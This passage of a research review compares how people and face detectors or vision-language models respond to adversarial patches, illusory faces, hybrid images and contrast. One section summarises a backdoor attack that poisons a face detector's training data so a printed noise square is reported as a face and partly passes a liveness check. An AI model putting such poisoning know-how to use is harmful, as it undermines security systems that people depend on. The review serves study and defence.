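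Optimizing against a strong detector can therefore produce something people recognize as a face, which suggests that people and the detector use some of the same features. But a small change to the goal produced patches that hid most faces from the detector without looking like a face themselves. The evidence about how the detector responded is solid, though the claims about what looks like a face again rest on the researchers' own judgment.

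A spoof image must meet a third requirement, which is to get a high face score even though people do not see it as a face. These experiments don't show whether moving a picture towards a cover texture would produce such an image for a neural face detector.

### False faces in neural detectors

Neural detectors mistake some objects for faces even without an attack. For *Understanding Fake Faces*, Natsume, Inoue and colleagues gathered nearly 78,000 of these false faces from large photograph collections, and found that, to people, they looked very different from faces. They then trained a new network to separate the false faces from other objects, without showing it any real faces. The network recognized 99.9% of real faces, and 98.7% of the pictures it accepted were real faces.

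This suggests that the false faces share something with real faces that people do not notice, but there are other possible explanations. The pictures without faces all came from one photograph collection, so the network may partly have learned to recognize that collection. Some real people may also have remained among the false faces, because the researchers removed them automatically.

Someone with access to a detector's training data can make it report faces that aren't there. In *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Face Detection*, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) altered a small share of the training pictures for RetinaFace so that it learned to treat a meaningless pattern as a face. One pattern was a square of random noise with a blue border. In the best versions, detection of the planted patterns scored between 92% and 97%, while performance on ordinary photographs stayed within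 half a point of normal. When they printed the bordered pattern on white paper and held it in front of a camera, the detector consistently reported a face, though they give no rate for this test.

People would see a square of noise, so this is a clear case of an image that shows a face only to the detector. The pattern still works when printed, which McCoyd and Wagner's reported experiments did not test. But the detector responds to the pattern because someone trained it to, so the result does not show how easily a search could find a false face for a RetinaFace trained normally.

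Le Roux and colleagues also passed the false faces to a second network, which checks whether a face is live or a trick such as a photograph. In the worst case, this network accepted 71.4% of them as live. They did not test whether a system would then identify the pattern as a person. As a defense, they recommend comparing the detector's results with those of another, independently trained detector, which is unlikely to have learned the same pattern.

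### Networks trained to resist small changes

Adversarial training makes a network harder to fool. During training, an attack repeatedly changes the pictures by small amounts to cause errors, and the network learns to give the correct answer anyway. If this removes the network's sensitivity to details that people ignore, an attacker should have to make changes that people can see.

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used an ordinary network and several adversarially trained ones to find changes to animal photographs that would alter the label. They then showed the changed photographs to people online for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose from nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab.

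Each image's changes were limited in total size, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The largest limit was 30. Each picture has 150,528 numbers, so if brightness runs from 0 to 1, a limit of 30 allows a typical change of 30 / √150,528, or about 0.08, per number. That is about 20 of the 255 brightness levels, and random changes of this size do not usually affect what people see.

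Image changes generated with the ordinary network barely affected people's answers. With changes of the same size from one of the adversarially trained networks, people failed to name the original animal about 90% of the time. When Gaziv and colleagues aimed for a particular new animal, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a photograph of the new animal, with the change limited to the same size, had no such effect. Viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the result does not depend on a brief glimpse.

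Adversarial training narrowed the gap considerably but did not close it. Changes to an image typically had to be about twice as large to shift people's answers as often as a similarly trained network's. Some pictures with changes between those two sizes therefore alter only the network's answer.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) tested a very robust network on 10,000 small photographs in ten classes, each altered to try to make the network misclassify it. No color value changed by more than 8 of 255 levels. The network misclassified 2,629 of the altered photographs. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a vision-language model, then labeled those photographs. By the team's rule, 1,902 still showed the original object and 727 no longer did.

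In 39% of those 727 pictures, or about 280, most of the human raters made the same mistake as the network. That is roughly one in nine of all the successful attacks. In most of the rest, people could still recognize the object that the network got wrong. The exact shares are uncertain because there were only three raters, all from the team. Still, Bartoldson and colleagues show that a benchmark can exaggerate the gap between networks and people if it counts every changed answer as the network's mistake, since some of the pictures had changed enough to mislead people too.

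Other recent work gives more reason for caution. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compares how networks and two visual areas of the macaque brain separate the same pictures into categories. Adversarially trained networks were similar to one another, but not to the monkeys' brains. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) concludes that a network can resist adversarial images without categorizing images as people do.

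*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) offers a geometric explanation based on, roughly, the number of independent ways a picture can vary while an observer still puts it in the same class. This number is far larger for networks than for people, even after adversarial training. The most robust networks came close to people only for the classes with the least variation.

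These results are consistent with Gaziv and colleagues'. Adversarial training trains a network on small changes to its training photographs, and a network that agrees with people about those may still disagree with them about pictures that look nothing like a photograph. A search that turns a face into granite has to change the original a lot. The best evidence that adversarial training would still help with such large changes is an additional test in which Gaziv and colleagues started from pure noise. People chose the intended animal 70% of the time, although the pictures of some animals were unconvincing. Since people had to choose one of nine animals, the test does not show whether they would have noticed an animal without being asked.

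## Tests of people and detectors on the same illusory faces

The next group of experiments used pictures in which people often see faces that aren't there, an effect called face pareidolia. Most are photographs of ordinary things, such as power outlets and car fronts, and a few are random noise. Because nobody altered or optimized these pictures to mislead a person or a machine, they can show how people and detectors respond to illusory faces that arise by accident.

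A person can truthfully say that an electrical outlet looks like a face and that it does not contain one. A detector that reports no face matches only the second answer. The measured gap between people and detectors therefore depends partly on which question a study asks, and these studies did not all ask the same one.

### Pictures that a Viola-Jones detector took for faces

In *Faces in Places*, 't Hart, Abresch and Einhäuser (2011) ran OpenCV's default Viola-Jones face detector on films that people had recorded with a head-mounted camera while exploring freely. They sorted the detections by hand into real faces and false positives, discarding posters, statues and mannequins. For comparison, they cut "non-faces" of the same size from the same positions in frames where the detector had reported nothing. They used 50 pictures of each kind, all reduced to 70 by 70 pixels.

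Eight people saw two of these pictures side by side for 20 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that cut off further viewing. They had to look as fast as possible towards the side where the face had been. Eight other people did the same task but pressed a button instead.

| Pair shown | Picture chosen | First eye movement | Button press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illusory face and non-face | Illusory face | 55.5% | 51.8% |
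| Real face and illusory face | Real face | 72.9% | 80.2% |
| Real face and non-face | Real face | 77.4% | 82.5% |

When responding with eye movements, all eight people chose the illusory face over the non-face more than half the time (52.8% to 57.5%). If people either respond to something face-like or guess, a rate of 55.5% means that the illusory face determined the choice in 11% of trials, since 11% plus half of the other 89% is 55.5%. By the same calculation, a real face paired with a non-face determined the choice in about 55% of trials. The detector's false positives therefore determined people's choices about a fifth as often as real faces did.

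Brightness and contrast do not explain the preference. People tended to choose pictures that were brighter or had more contrast, but the illusory faces and non-faces did not differ reliably in either. The arrangement of light and dark matters more. In another experiment, turning an illusory face on its side made people choose it less often, as it did with a real face. Color helped people pick the real face but did not remove the effect of turning. When 't Hart and colleagues averaged all 50 illusory faces, the result had recognizable places for eyes, nose and mouth, while the average of the non-faces had none.

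't Hart and colleagues also reduced the photographs they had used for their real faces to pure black and white, a format in which people can still recognize faces well. The detector found 28 of 50 faces when they based the brightness cutoff between black and white on the whole photograph, and 44 when they based it on the face area alone. They judged that people would also struggle with most of the faces the detector missed with the whole-photograph cutoff.

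So people and the detector share some errors, as expected if both rely on dark eyes above bright cheeks. But the experiment used only illusory faces that the detector had already accepted, so it can test whether people share the detector's false alarms, but not whether the detector would respond to faces that people see in things.

### Why agreement may last only for a glance

When people responded by pressing a button, their preference for illusory faces was 51.8%, not reliably different from chance. 't Hart and colleagues conclude that people share the detector's errors only in a fast, early stage of vision that directs the eyes, and that a deliberate response draws on later processing. They add that nobody would mistake any of these pictures for a real face with longer viewing, though they did not measure this.

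The button experiment tested only eight people, whose individual rates ranged from 43.4% to 64.0%. The 95% confidence interval around their average runs from about 46% to 57%, which includes the 55.5% found with eye movements. The two experiments are therefore compatible with either a real difference between eye movements and button presses or none.

*Rapid and dynamic processing of face pareidolia in the human brain* (Wardle, Taubert and colleagues, 2020) provides better evidence that the brain's response changes quickly. The researchers collected 32 photographs of objects in which people see faces, 32 of similar objects without a face (a second coffee cup, for example), and 32 of human faces. They showed each picture to 22 people for 200 milliseconds while recording the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. A program then learned to use these recordings to tell the three kinds of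 picture apart.

The program was best at separating illusory faces from the matching objects about 160 milliseconds after a picture appeared, which was also when it first separated human faces well from objects. Its accuracy peaked again at about 260 milliseconds for human faces, but not for illusory ones. By then, the brain responded to an illusory face much as it did to any other object. If people first saw a cup and then slowly decided that it resembled a face, the peak for illusory faces would have come later.

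Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, reanalyzed the same recordings and found that the response to illusory faces was most face-like at 165 milliseconds and most object-like at 255. From 130 milliseconds on, it stayed closer to the response to objects than to the response to real faces. The early response is face-like only compared with the response to a similar object, which fits the small preference in the eye-movement experiment.

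This suggests why people might agree with the detector more at first glance than after a closer look. A coarse check for a face-like pattern would accept some of the same pictures as a Viola-Jones detector. A person would then be able to reject them using color, texture and the identity of the object, but the detector uses only brightness and has no later stage that could add this information. An earlier study by Einhäuser and others, cited by 't Hart and colleagues, found something similar outside the laboratory. People exploring freely turned their heads towards places where the detector reported false faces, but often did not follow with a precise eye movement.

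The explanation still combines two different sets of pictures. Wardle and colleagues used illusory faces that people had picked out, and nobody seems to have recorded the same brain responses to a detector's false positives. It is also unclear how strongly illusory faces attract attention. *A behavioral advantage for the face pareidolia illusion in peripheral vision* (Saurels, Peluso and Taubert, 2024) reports an advantage for them in a task that required fast eye movements. But *Attentional capture by real and illusory faces* reports a failure to replicate the finding that real and illusory faces capture attention.

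People still see the resemblance to a face after longer viewing has corrected their belief that a face is there. Wardle and colleagues asked 20 people to rate how easily they could see a face in each picture, on a scale from 0 to 10. Illusory faces averaged 6.3, compared with 0.7 for the matching objects and 10.0 for human faces.

### Pictures in which people saw faces

In *Seeing Faces in Things*, Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024) worked in the opposite direction, starting with illusory faces that a person had seen. They searched a huge collection of web images for phrases such as "faces in things" and "accidental faces". One annotator removed pictures with real human or animal faces and drew boxes around the illusory ones until there were 5,000 pictures. The annotator also noted how hard each face was to spot and what it resembled most.

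Hamilton and colleagues ran two versions of RetinaFace on the test pictures, one built on a small network called MobileNet and the other on a larger one called ResNet50. They scored each version by average precision, which is calculated by ranking the detector's reports from most to least confident, then averaging the share of correct reports as the list grows to include more of the marked faces. A detector that ranks every marked face above every false report scores 100%. The score covers the whole range of confidence thresholds, so a strict threshold alone cannot explain a low score.

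| Further training | MobileNet version | ResNet50 version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| More human faces | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Illusory faces | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| Animal and illusory faces | 36.4% | 31.7% |

Without further training, both versions mostly ignored the faces that the annotator had seen. The second row, a control, shows that additional training alone makes little difference. For the animal row, Hamilton and colleagues used 22,451 faces from 334 species. They also distorted the ordinary training photographs. Blur, fog, noise and a filter that keeps mainly edges helped slightly, but most other distortions did not help.

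Hamilton and colleagues write that training on animal faces closes about half of the gap between training on human faces and training on illusory ones. Their figures support this for the ResNet50 version, which gained 11.8 of 23.5 points, but the MobileNet version gained only 6.9 of 24.1 (29%). They propose that people see illusory faces partly because their ancestors had to notice animals as well as other people. The experiment is compatible with this idea but hardly tests it, since it shows only that a detector trained on more varied faces accepts more varied things as faces.

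The scores also have no human equivalent. One annotator's boxes define the right answers, and a second person would not have drawn all the same boxes. In *The strength of face pareidolia varies across images*, Villani and Maiello (2026) asked seven people to rate how face-like pictures were. They used 75 of these pictures, 25 at each of three levels of difficulty, plus 25 pictures without an illusory face. The average correlation between participants' ratings was 0.70, so they agreed substantially but not completely.

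Villani and Maiello also ran both versions of RetinaFace on the same pictures, after the detectors had been trained on illusory faces. People found fewer of the faces and took longer on the hard pictures than on the easy ones, and the detectors' confidence was also lower. A trained detector can therefore reproduce the broad order of difficulty, but this does not show that it has trouble with the same individual pictures as people do.

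Similar failures occur with other illusory shapes. In *Diamonds in the Sky*, Horovicz, Hel-Or and Moses (2026) cut 250 clouds from photographs of the sky and ran two general recognition systems on them. Neither system found an animal in any cloud, although people reported seeing animals in some. Horovicz and colleagues then used an image generator to turn each cloud into an animal and blended the result with the original cloud. They looked for the smallest share of the generated picture at which a recognition system reported the animal with enough confidence, which measured how much more evidence the system needed than the cloud supplied.

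### The peak at medium complexity

People do not see faces in a blank wall or in the fine static of an untuned television. Hamilton and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which a face has four regions: two for the eyes, one for the nose and one for the mouth. Each region must contain exactly one feature of its own kind and none of the other three kinds.

Suppose that features are scattered at random, with an average of L features of each kind per region. The number of features of one kind in a region then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of finding exactly n is

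Lⁿ × e^(−L) / n!

The chance of exactly one correct feature is therefore L × e^(−L). The chance of no feature of one wrong kind is e^(−L), so for all three wrong kinds it is e^(−3L). Multiplying these gives the chance that one region looks right, which is L × e^(−4L). All four regions have to look right at once, so the chance of an illusory face is

P = (L × e^(−4L))⁴ = L⁴ × e^(−16L).

To find the peak, take the logarithm, 4 × log L − 16L, and set its slope to zero. This gives 4/L − 16 = 0, so L = 1/4. With four kinds of feature, each region then contains one feature on average. (The general formula in the paper leaves out the e^(−L) for the correct feature, which would put the peak at 1/3, but the paper's own example with four regions includes it.)

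| Features of each kind per region (L) | Features of all kinds per region | Illusory faces per million tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 0.25 | 5.6 |
| 1/8 | 0.5 | 33 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 72 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 21 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.1 |

Illusory faces are rare when L is small, because a picture has too few features to make a face, and when L is large, because every region almost certainly contains something that does not belong there. The model requires too many features for a face, since Paras and Webster say that a pair of dark spots was usually enough in their mirrored noise. Requiring fewer features would make illusory faces more common and move the peak, but not remove it. With only two regions and two kinds of feature, for example, P = L² × e^(−4L), which peaks at L = 1/2.

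A second model by Hamilton and colleagues gives the same kind of result without separate features. It treats a picture as a sum of light-dark waves of random strength and asks how likely these are to match the waves in a face. For one wave, let a be its strength in the face, σ² the variance of the random strengths, and γ² a measure of how much mismatch the observer tolerates. The probability of a match is proportional to

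e^(−a² / 2(σ² + γ²)) / √(σ² + γ²),

which is highest when σ² + γ² = a². Noise is therefore most likely to resemble a face if its contrast at each scale is about as strong as the face's. Adding finer waves allows a better likeness, but each one must also match, which multiplies the overall probability by another small factor.

To test the prediction, Hamilton and colleagues showed 14 people noise pictures with nine levels of fine detail. Each person saw 90 pictures three times, with no time limit, and counted from zero to nine faces in each, including any human or animal face they felt they saw. The counts were highest at a filter width of 16, which probably means that most detail finer than 16 cycles per image was missing. People still spent time on the finest noise, so they had not given up looking. Two more people who saw the pictures at half the size gave similar results, so poor eyesight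 for fine detail alone is unlikely to cause the peak.

Balas and Westrick (2026), in *Adults' and Children's Face Pareidolia in Symmetric Noise*, found that adults report fewer faces in noise whose contrast falls more steeply from coarse to fine detail, which fits the simpler side of the curve. Adults also report fewer faces when the noise keeps mainly horizontal or mainly vertical detail, which neither model predicts in its simple form.

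Hamilton and colleagues then gave 5,000 noise pictures to the further-trained versions of RetinaFace and counted every detection with a confidence above 10%. These counts peaked at medium complexity, as people's had, and so did those of a Viola-Jones detector in an additional test. People and the two detectors are very different observers, but the models suggest that almost any observer that looks for a fixed arrangement of parts would show such a peak. The comparison also uses average counts, so a person and a detector could produce the same curve while finding faces in entirely different pictures.

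### What a network has to learn to see illusory faces

Further training made RetinaFace respond to illusory faces, but people see them without practice. Gupta and Dobs asked which ordinary tasks would lead a network to respond to them too. They trained five networks of the same design on photographs of 1,714 people and 423 kinds of object, or on parts of that collection. One network was trained only to name objects, another only to identify people, and a third to do both. The fourth had all the faces grouped into a single category, and the fifth had all the objects grouped into one. None of the networks was trained on illusory faces.

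They then gave the networks Wardle and colleagues' 96 pictures, measured how differently each network responded to every pair, and compared these differences with the corresponding differences in brain activity. For the three networks that had learned to name objects, the correlation with the brain recordings peaked at 0.13 to 0.14. For the other two, it peaked at 0.07 and 0.08. Learning to identify people in addition to naming objects did not raise the correlation, contrary to what Gupta and Dobs had expected.

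In another test, Gupta and Dobs covered parts of illusory faces and observed how each network's output changed, to find out which parts led it to classify the picture as a face. In the network trained to name objects and identify people, 72% of the eye area supported the answer "face". In the other four networks, the share was between 42% and 52%, with no clear preference for "face" over "object". Gupta and Dobs conclude that human-like pareidolia may come from learning both to tell individual faces apart and to recognize objects in general.

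The evidence for this is narrow, since it rests on 32 illusory faces and small correlations. The networks also classify whole pictures, while a face detector locates faces within a scene. Still, the results fit Hamilton and colleagues' finding that what a network is trained on affects whether it responds to illusory faces, even if its design stays the same. RetinaFace is trained to find human faces and treat everything else as background, so its training does not require it to distinguish other objects from one another.

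### Models that answer in words

Vision-language models are trained on many kinds of pictures and their descriptions, so they might respond to illusory faces more like people do. In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) tested several of these models on Hamilton and colleagues' pictures and ran a newer copy of RetinaFace for comparison. They cropped each picture to the box the annotator had drawn.

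RetinaFace reported a face in 51 of 4,522 crops, or 1.1%. The rate was 2.5% for illusory faces that the annotator had judged human-like and 0.7% for the rest, which resembled animals, cartoons, aliens or something else. Tight cropping may have lowered these rates, because a face rarely fills the entire picture given to a detector. But Hamilton and colleagues used whole pictures and also found little response.

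The other models had to choose one of five categories: human, animal, cartoon, alien or other. The main version of the test described the first four as kinds of face and "other" as none of these. Chen and colleagues took 400 pictures whose illusory face the annotator had judged non-human and made three controls from each: a piece of the background, the face region cut into 64 tiles and shuffled, and a plain patch of the region's average color. If a model answers "human" because of the face-like arrangement, it should do so less often on the controls.

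| Model | Illusory face | Background | Shuffled | Plain color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59% | 12% | 25% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51% | 52% | 59% | 100% |
| CLIP, larger version | 44% | 51% | 87% | 87% |
| CLIP, smaller version | 19% | 28% | 86% | 31% |
| SmolVLM | 5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL both answered "human" for about half of the illusory faces, but only LLaVA-1.5 did so because of the arrangement. Qwen2-VL also answered "human" for every plain patch. When Chen and colleagues asked it to describe 20 such patches, it described a person each time, typically one standing in a room with a white wall and a window. It gave the same description when they sent no picture, so the answer must have come from the wording of the question and patterns the model learned in training.

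CLIP compares a picture with a short text for each category and chooses the closest match, however poor. The words "none of the above" describe nothing visible, so a shuffled face matches them badly and CLIP chooses one of the face categories instead. When Chen and colleagues used several texts per category and described "other" with phrases such as "household objects without a face", the smaller version's rate for plain patches fell from 31% to 0%. Both versions now chose "human" more often for illusory faces than for any of the three controls.

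The wording of the question also changed LLaVA-1.5's answers. When the question listed only the category names, the model answered "human" for about 11% of the illusory faces, slightly less often than for the backgrounds. When the question mentioned that the picture might contain a face-like pattern and widened "human" to include human-like patterns, the model answered "human" for nearly every picture, including all the plain patches.

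Not all of these "human" answers should be counted as false detections, because the annotator saw a face in all 400 regions. A model that answers "human" may have detected the same face-like pattern and only classified its resemblance differently. Across all the labeled pictures, LLaVA-1.5 chose one of the four kinds of face 81% of the time. SmolVLM did so only 14% of the time, although it answered "human" for 93% of real faces. SmolVLM was better at separating real faces from illusory ones, but it mostly failed to report the resemblance that the annotator saw.

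Chen and colleagues tested small models, the largest with seven billion parameters. Much stronger models now exist, and the percentages may not apply to them, but the same controls would be just as useful for testing them.

### Why the old and new detectors seem to err in opposite directions

The older Viola-Jones detector reported faces in scenery where people, given time, would see none, while the newer RetinaFace does not detect illusory faces that people see. Much of this difference comes from how the researchers chose their pictures.

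| Study | How the pictures were chosen | Disagreement it could find |
|---|---|---|
| 't Hart and colleagues | False positives of a Viola-Jones detector | The detector reports a face that people do not see |
| Hamilton and colleagues, photographs | Faces seen by one annotator | People see a face that the detector misses |
| Chen and colleagues | The same photographs | People see a face that the detector misses |
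| Hamilton and colleagues, noise | At random | Either, but only in average counts |

*Understanding Fake Faces* (2018) tests a Viola-Jones detector and an early neural detector on 1,313 photographs in which people see illusory faces and 1,313 photographs without faces. This separates the effect of the detector's age from the effect of the choice of pictures.

| Detector | Illusory faces | No face | Real faces |
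|---|---|---|---|
| Viola-Jones | 1.1% | 0.8% | 87.4% |
| Neural | 7.1% | 1.8% | 86.6% |

The old detector also missed almost all the faces that people saw in things. It reported a face in about 14 of the illusory-face pictures and 11 of the faceless ones, which is practically no difference. The neural detector responded to illusory faces about four times as often as to faceless pictures. Both generations therefore miss illusory faces in pictures that people chose, and the older one was no more likely to detect them.

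The Viola-Jones method shares some of its false positives with people but misses the illusory faces they notice most. The agreement is weak, since people in the eye-movement experiment preferred the method's false positives only slightly, and only when they had 20 milliseconds to look. Illusory faces that amuse people on the web often have bright eyes, a strange outline or a mouth where the nose should be. People can still see a face despite these features, but the features break the pattern of dark eyes above bright cheeks that the cascade tests for.

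Some of the difference between the detectors is probably real, however. 't Hart and colleagues call the default Viola-Jones detector "rather liberal", meaning it produced far more false positives than misses on their films. It tests a huge number of windows in every frame, which adds to the false positives, and it cannot use color or fine texture to reject a patch of leaves that has the right pattern.

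Neural detectors can use both, and their training encourages this. The people who labeled WIDER FACE marked human faces, so an outlet or a car front in one of those photographs would normally count as background. Every time RetinaFace gave such an object a high score in training, its weights would have changed to lower that score. This is useful for a camera that has to find people, because it should not focus on an outlet. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation directly, for example by removing such objects from the training photographs. But it would account for the large effect of further training on illusory faces, in which the same kinds of objects were labeled as faces.

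## Tests of people and models on hybrid images

An illusory face can show whether an observer responds to a face-like pattern, but not which scale of detail caused the response. Strict hybrids can show which scale did, but the hybrid experiments described earlier tested only people. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) gave people and vision-language models the same hybrids in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*. The pictures show objects and animals, not human faces, so the results are only indirect evidence about face detection.

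### Coarse and fine pictures of objects

Each hybrid combined the frequencies below a cutoff from one photograph with the higher frequencies from another. In the main experiment, the cutoff was 15% of the maximum frequency. The hybrids were 448 pixels wide, so the maximum was 224 cycles per image and the cutoff was about 34. The photographs came from 16 classes, such as bicycle, cat and clock, and every ordered pair of classes appeared in seven hybrids, for a total of 1,680.

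People and models answered the question "Which option best describes the image?" The models chose from all 16 class names, while people chose from eight that always included the two correct ones. Users of mobile apps gave ten answers per hybrid, on their own devices. Gavrikov and colleagues counted only answers that named one of the two pictures.

People chose the coarse picture 79.5% of the time. The four models in the main comparison chose it less often, at 42.1% for Gemma-4-E4B, 44.1% for Gemma-4-12B, 55.8% for Qwen3.5-9B and 60.4% for InternVL3.5-8B. None of the 15 models in the full set chose it more than 61% of the time at its usual settings.

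Gemma-4-E4B's rate was near 50% because it strongly favored the coarse picture in some hybrids and the fine one in others, not because it was undecided. In the average hybrid, it put about 98% of the probability it gave to the two correct answers on one of them. The people in Oliva and Schyns's experiments also typically noticed only one of the two scenes.

### A preference that depends on the cutoff

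Gavrikov and colleagues then moved the cutoff and tested the four models again.

| Cutoff | Cycles per image | Models choosing the coarse picture | People choosing the coarse picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11 | at most 1.3% | not tested |
| 15% | 34 | 42.1% to 60.4% | 79.5% |
| 30% | 67 | 92.7% to 96.4% | not tested |
| 50% or more | 112 or more | at least 99.9% | not tested |

The models almost always chose the fine picture at the lowest cutoff and the coarse one at the higher cutoffs. They differed substantially from one another only at 15%. It therefore makes no sense to say that a model "prefers fine detail" without giving the cutoff. If the models' rates in the table rise steadily between 15% and 30%, each model reaches the human rate of 79.5% somewhere in that range, so raising the cutoff from 15% to less than 30% would remove the difference between that model and people.

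Display size also affects how well people see the fine picture. A hybrid 5 cm wide on a phone held 30 cm away spans about 9.5 degrees, and its fine picture runs from 3.5 to 24 cycles per degree. On a monitor 60 cm away, a hybrid 25 cm wide spans 23.5 degrees, and the same fine picture runs from 1.4 to 9.5 cycles per degree. People see contrast best at a few cycles per degree and much less well above that, so a large part of the fine picture is harder to see on the phone. Gavrikov and colleagues did not control screen size or viewing distance, and they think small screens probably contributed to the human preference for the coarse picture.

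A vision-language model divides a picture into pieces and represents each as a token, a list of numbers that the rest of the model processes. Users of Gemma-4-E4B can limit the number of tokens per picture without retraining the model, for example to save computing time. With the usual limit of 1,120, the model chose the coarse picture 42.1% of the time. This rose to 60.5% with a limit of 280 and 80.5% with a limit of 70, about the same as people. With fewer tokens, each one covers a larger part of the picture, and the finest detail averages out first, much as it does for a viewer who steps back.

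### Prompts and steering tokens

Gavrikov and colleagues also tried to make the models use one particular scale. They had a language model write and improve questions that asked for the coarse or the fine picture, and kept the most effective ones. For two of the models, they trained 32 extra tokens, called steering tokens, that the model processes together with the picture's tokens. Training changed only these steering tokens, not the model. The final test used classes of objects that had not appeared in training.

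| Model | Coarse, neutral question | Coarse, best prompt | Coarse, steering tokens | Fine, neutral question | Fine, best prompt | Fine, steering tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 42.1% | 57.1% | not tested | 57.9% | 65.3% | not tested |
| Gemma-4-12B | 44.1% | 56.5% | not tested | 55.9% | 66.7% | not tested |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 60.4% | 67.5% | 98.8% | 39.6% | 47.9% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.8% | 63.1% | 99.3% | 44.2% | 58.2% | 87.4% |

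Prompts raised the rates by 7 to 15 points, while steering tokens brought three of the four rates close to 100%. Gavrikov and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on each layer of the models to name both objects in a hybrid. Its accuracy never exceeded 72%, compared with 96% to 99% when the two objects were side by side. This suggests that prompts had so little effect because the part of the model that processes the question receives the two scales in a form that is hard to separate. Steering tokens act earlier, while the model is still processing the picture.

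Adding five solved examples to the prompt changed the rates by less than 8 points. The models usually described both objects in the examples, but almost never inferred that the correct answer was always the coarse one or always the fine one. People in Oliva and Schyns's experiment settled on one scale after only six pictures, without instruction.

The success of the steering tokens shows that the two models could extract either picture, so their usual answers do not reflect everything they can detect. Someone who hides a face at one scale therefore cannot count on a model to keep ignoring it.

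### The band of frequencies that networks use

An older method adds noise at one scale at a time and measures how much an observer tolerates. Observers tolerate little noise at the scales they rely on. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) used this method to compare 14 people with 76 networks that classify objects. They made photographs gray, reduced their contrast to 20%, and added noise in one of seven frequency bands, centered at 1.75 to 112 cycles per image. Each band was one octave wide, so its highest frequency was twice its lowest. For each band, they found the amount of noise that reduced accuracy to 50%.

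People were most sensitive to noise somewhere between 28 and 56 cycles per image, and their sensitive band was 1.0 octave wide. The networks' bands were 2.30 to 5.98 octaves wide, so the highest frequency in each band was about 5 to 63 times the lowest. Noise that is too coarse or too fine to bother a person can therefore make a network fail. This fits Wilber and colleagues' finding that random noise on every pixel made Facebook's detector miss faces that people found easily, although Subramanian and colleagues did not test face detectors.

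A network with adversarial training had the widest band. Among networks that differed only in the amount of this training, those with more of it had wider bands. This need not contradict Gaziv and colleagues' result that changes made with adversarially trained networks also alter people's answers, because adversarial training doesn't specifically train a network to ignore noise at scales that people don't use.

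These measurements also suggest that, like the models, people would probably switch from the fine picture to the coarse one between Gavrikov and colleagues' lower and higher cutoffs. If human sensitivity peaks at 28 cycles per image, a one-octave band runs from about 20 to 40 cycles, mostly below the 15% cutoff. If it peaks at 56, the band runs from about 40 to 79, entirely above that cutoff. In both cases, the fine picture fills the whole band at a cutoff of 11 cycles, and the coarse picture fills most or all of it at a cutoff of 67. This is only a rough guide, because Subramanian and colleagues note that, in people, adding noise at a frequency and removing that frequency give different results.

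### Blurring a network's input

If networks disagree with people because they use detail that people miss, removing that detail should improve agreement. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* by blurring pictures before giving them to already trained networks. They compared the networks' answers with existing answers from people who had seen the unblurred pictures for 200 milliseconds. Many of these pictures contained distortions such as noise or inverted colors.

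They measured error consistency, which shows whether two observers fail on the same pictures:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two observers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. A κ of 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance given their accuracies, and a κ of 1 means they always agree. Wolff and colleagues also used pictures with the shape of one object and the surface texture of another, and counted how often an observer classified the picture by its shape.

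| Observer | Error consistency with people | Answers that follow shape | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, original pictures | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 pixels and enlarged again | 0.35 | 91% | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |

OpenCLIP, an openly available network trained on pictures and their captions, agreed most with people after a blur with a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels in a picture 224 pixels wide. This blur halves the contrast at about 17 cycles per image. Most of the other networks tested also agreed more with people after some blurring.

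The rise in κ overstates the improvement in agreement. If the averages in the table applied to a single set of pictures, a person would agree with the original network on about 73% of them and with the network given blurred input on about 75%. Part of the rise in κ comes from the network's lower accuracy, which reduces the agreement expected by chance.

Wolff and colleagues explain the result by the short viewing time. People are less sensitive to fine detail in a picture that appears for only 200 milliseconds, and the best blur removes roughly the same detail. When they filtered the pictures with a measured human sensitivity curve instead, κ was 0.365, almost the same as with the blur. The explanation is plausible, but it means the result applies only to brief glimpses. Someone who looks for longer can use finer detail, so the same blur might remove too much.

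### The contrast that models need

A plain cover hides a face by making it faint, so the gap also depends on how much contrast each observer needs. Contrast sensitivity is 1 divided by the lowest contrast that an observer can detect, so an observer who needs at least 2% contrast to detect a pattern has a sensitivity of 50.

Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, measured contrast sensitivity in eight small, openly available vision-language models. They showed each model noise at one scale at a time, varied its contrast, and asked whether the picture contained a pattern. A model's threshold was the contrast at which it answered yes half the time. The correlation between a model's sensitivity curve and the human one ranged from 0.31 to 0.86. Correlation compares only the shapes of the curves, and the model with the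 highest correlation tied for the largest error in actual sensitivity. No model matched people in both curve shape and actual sensitivity.

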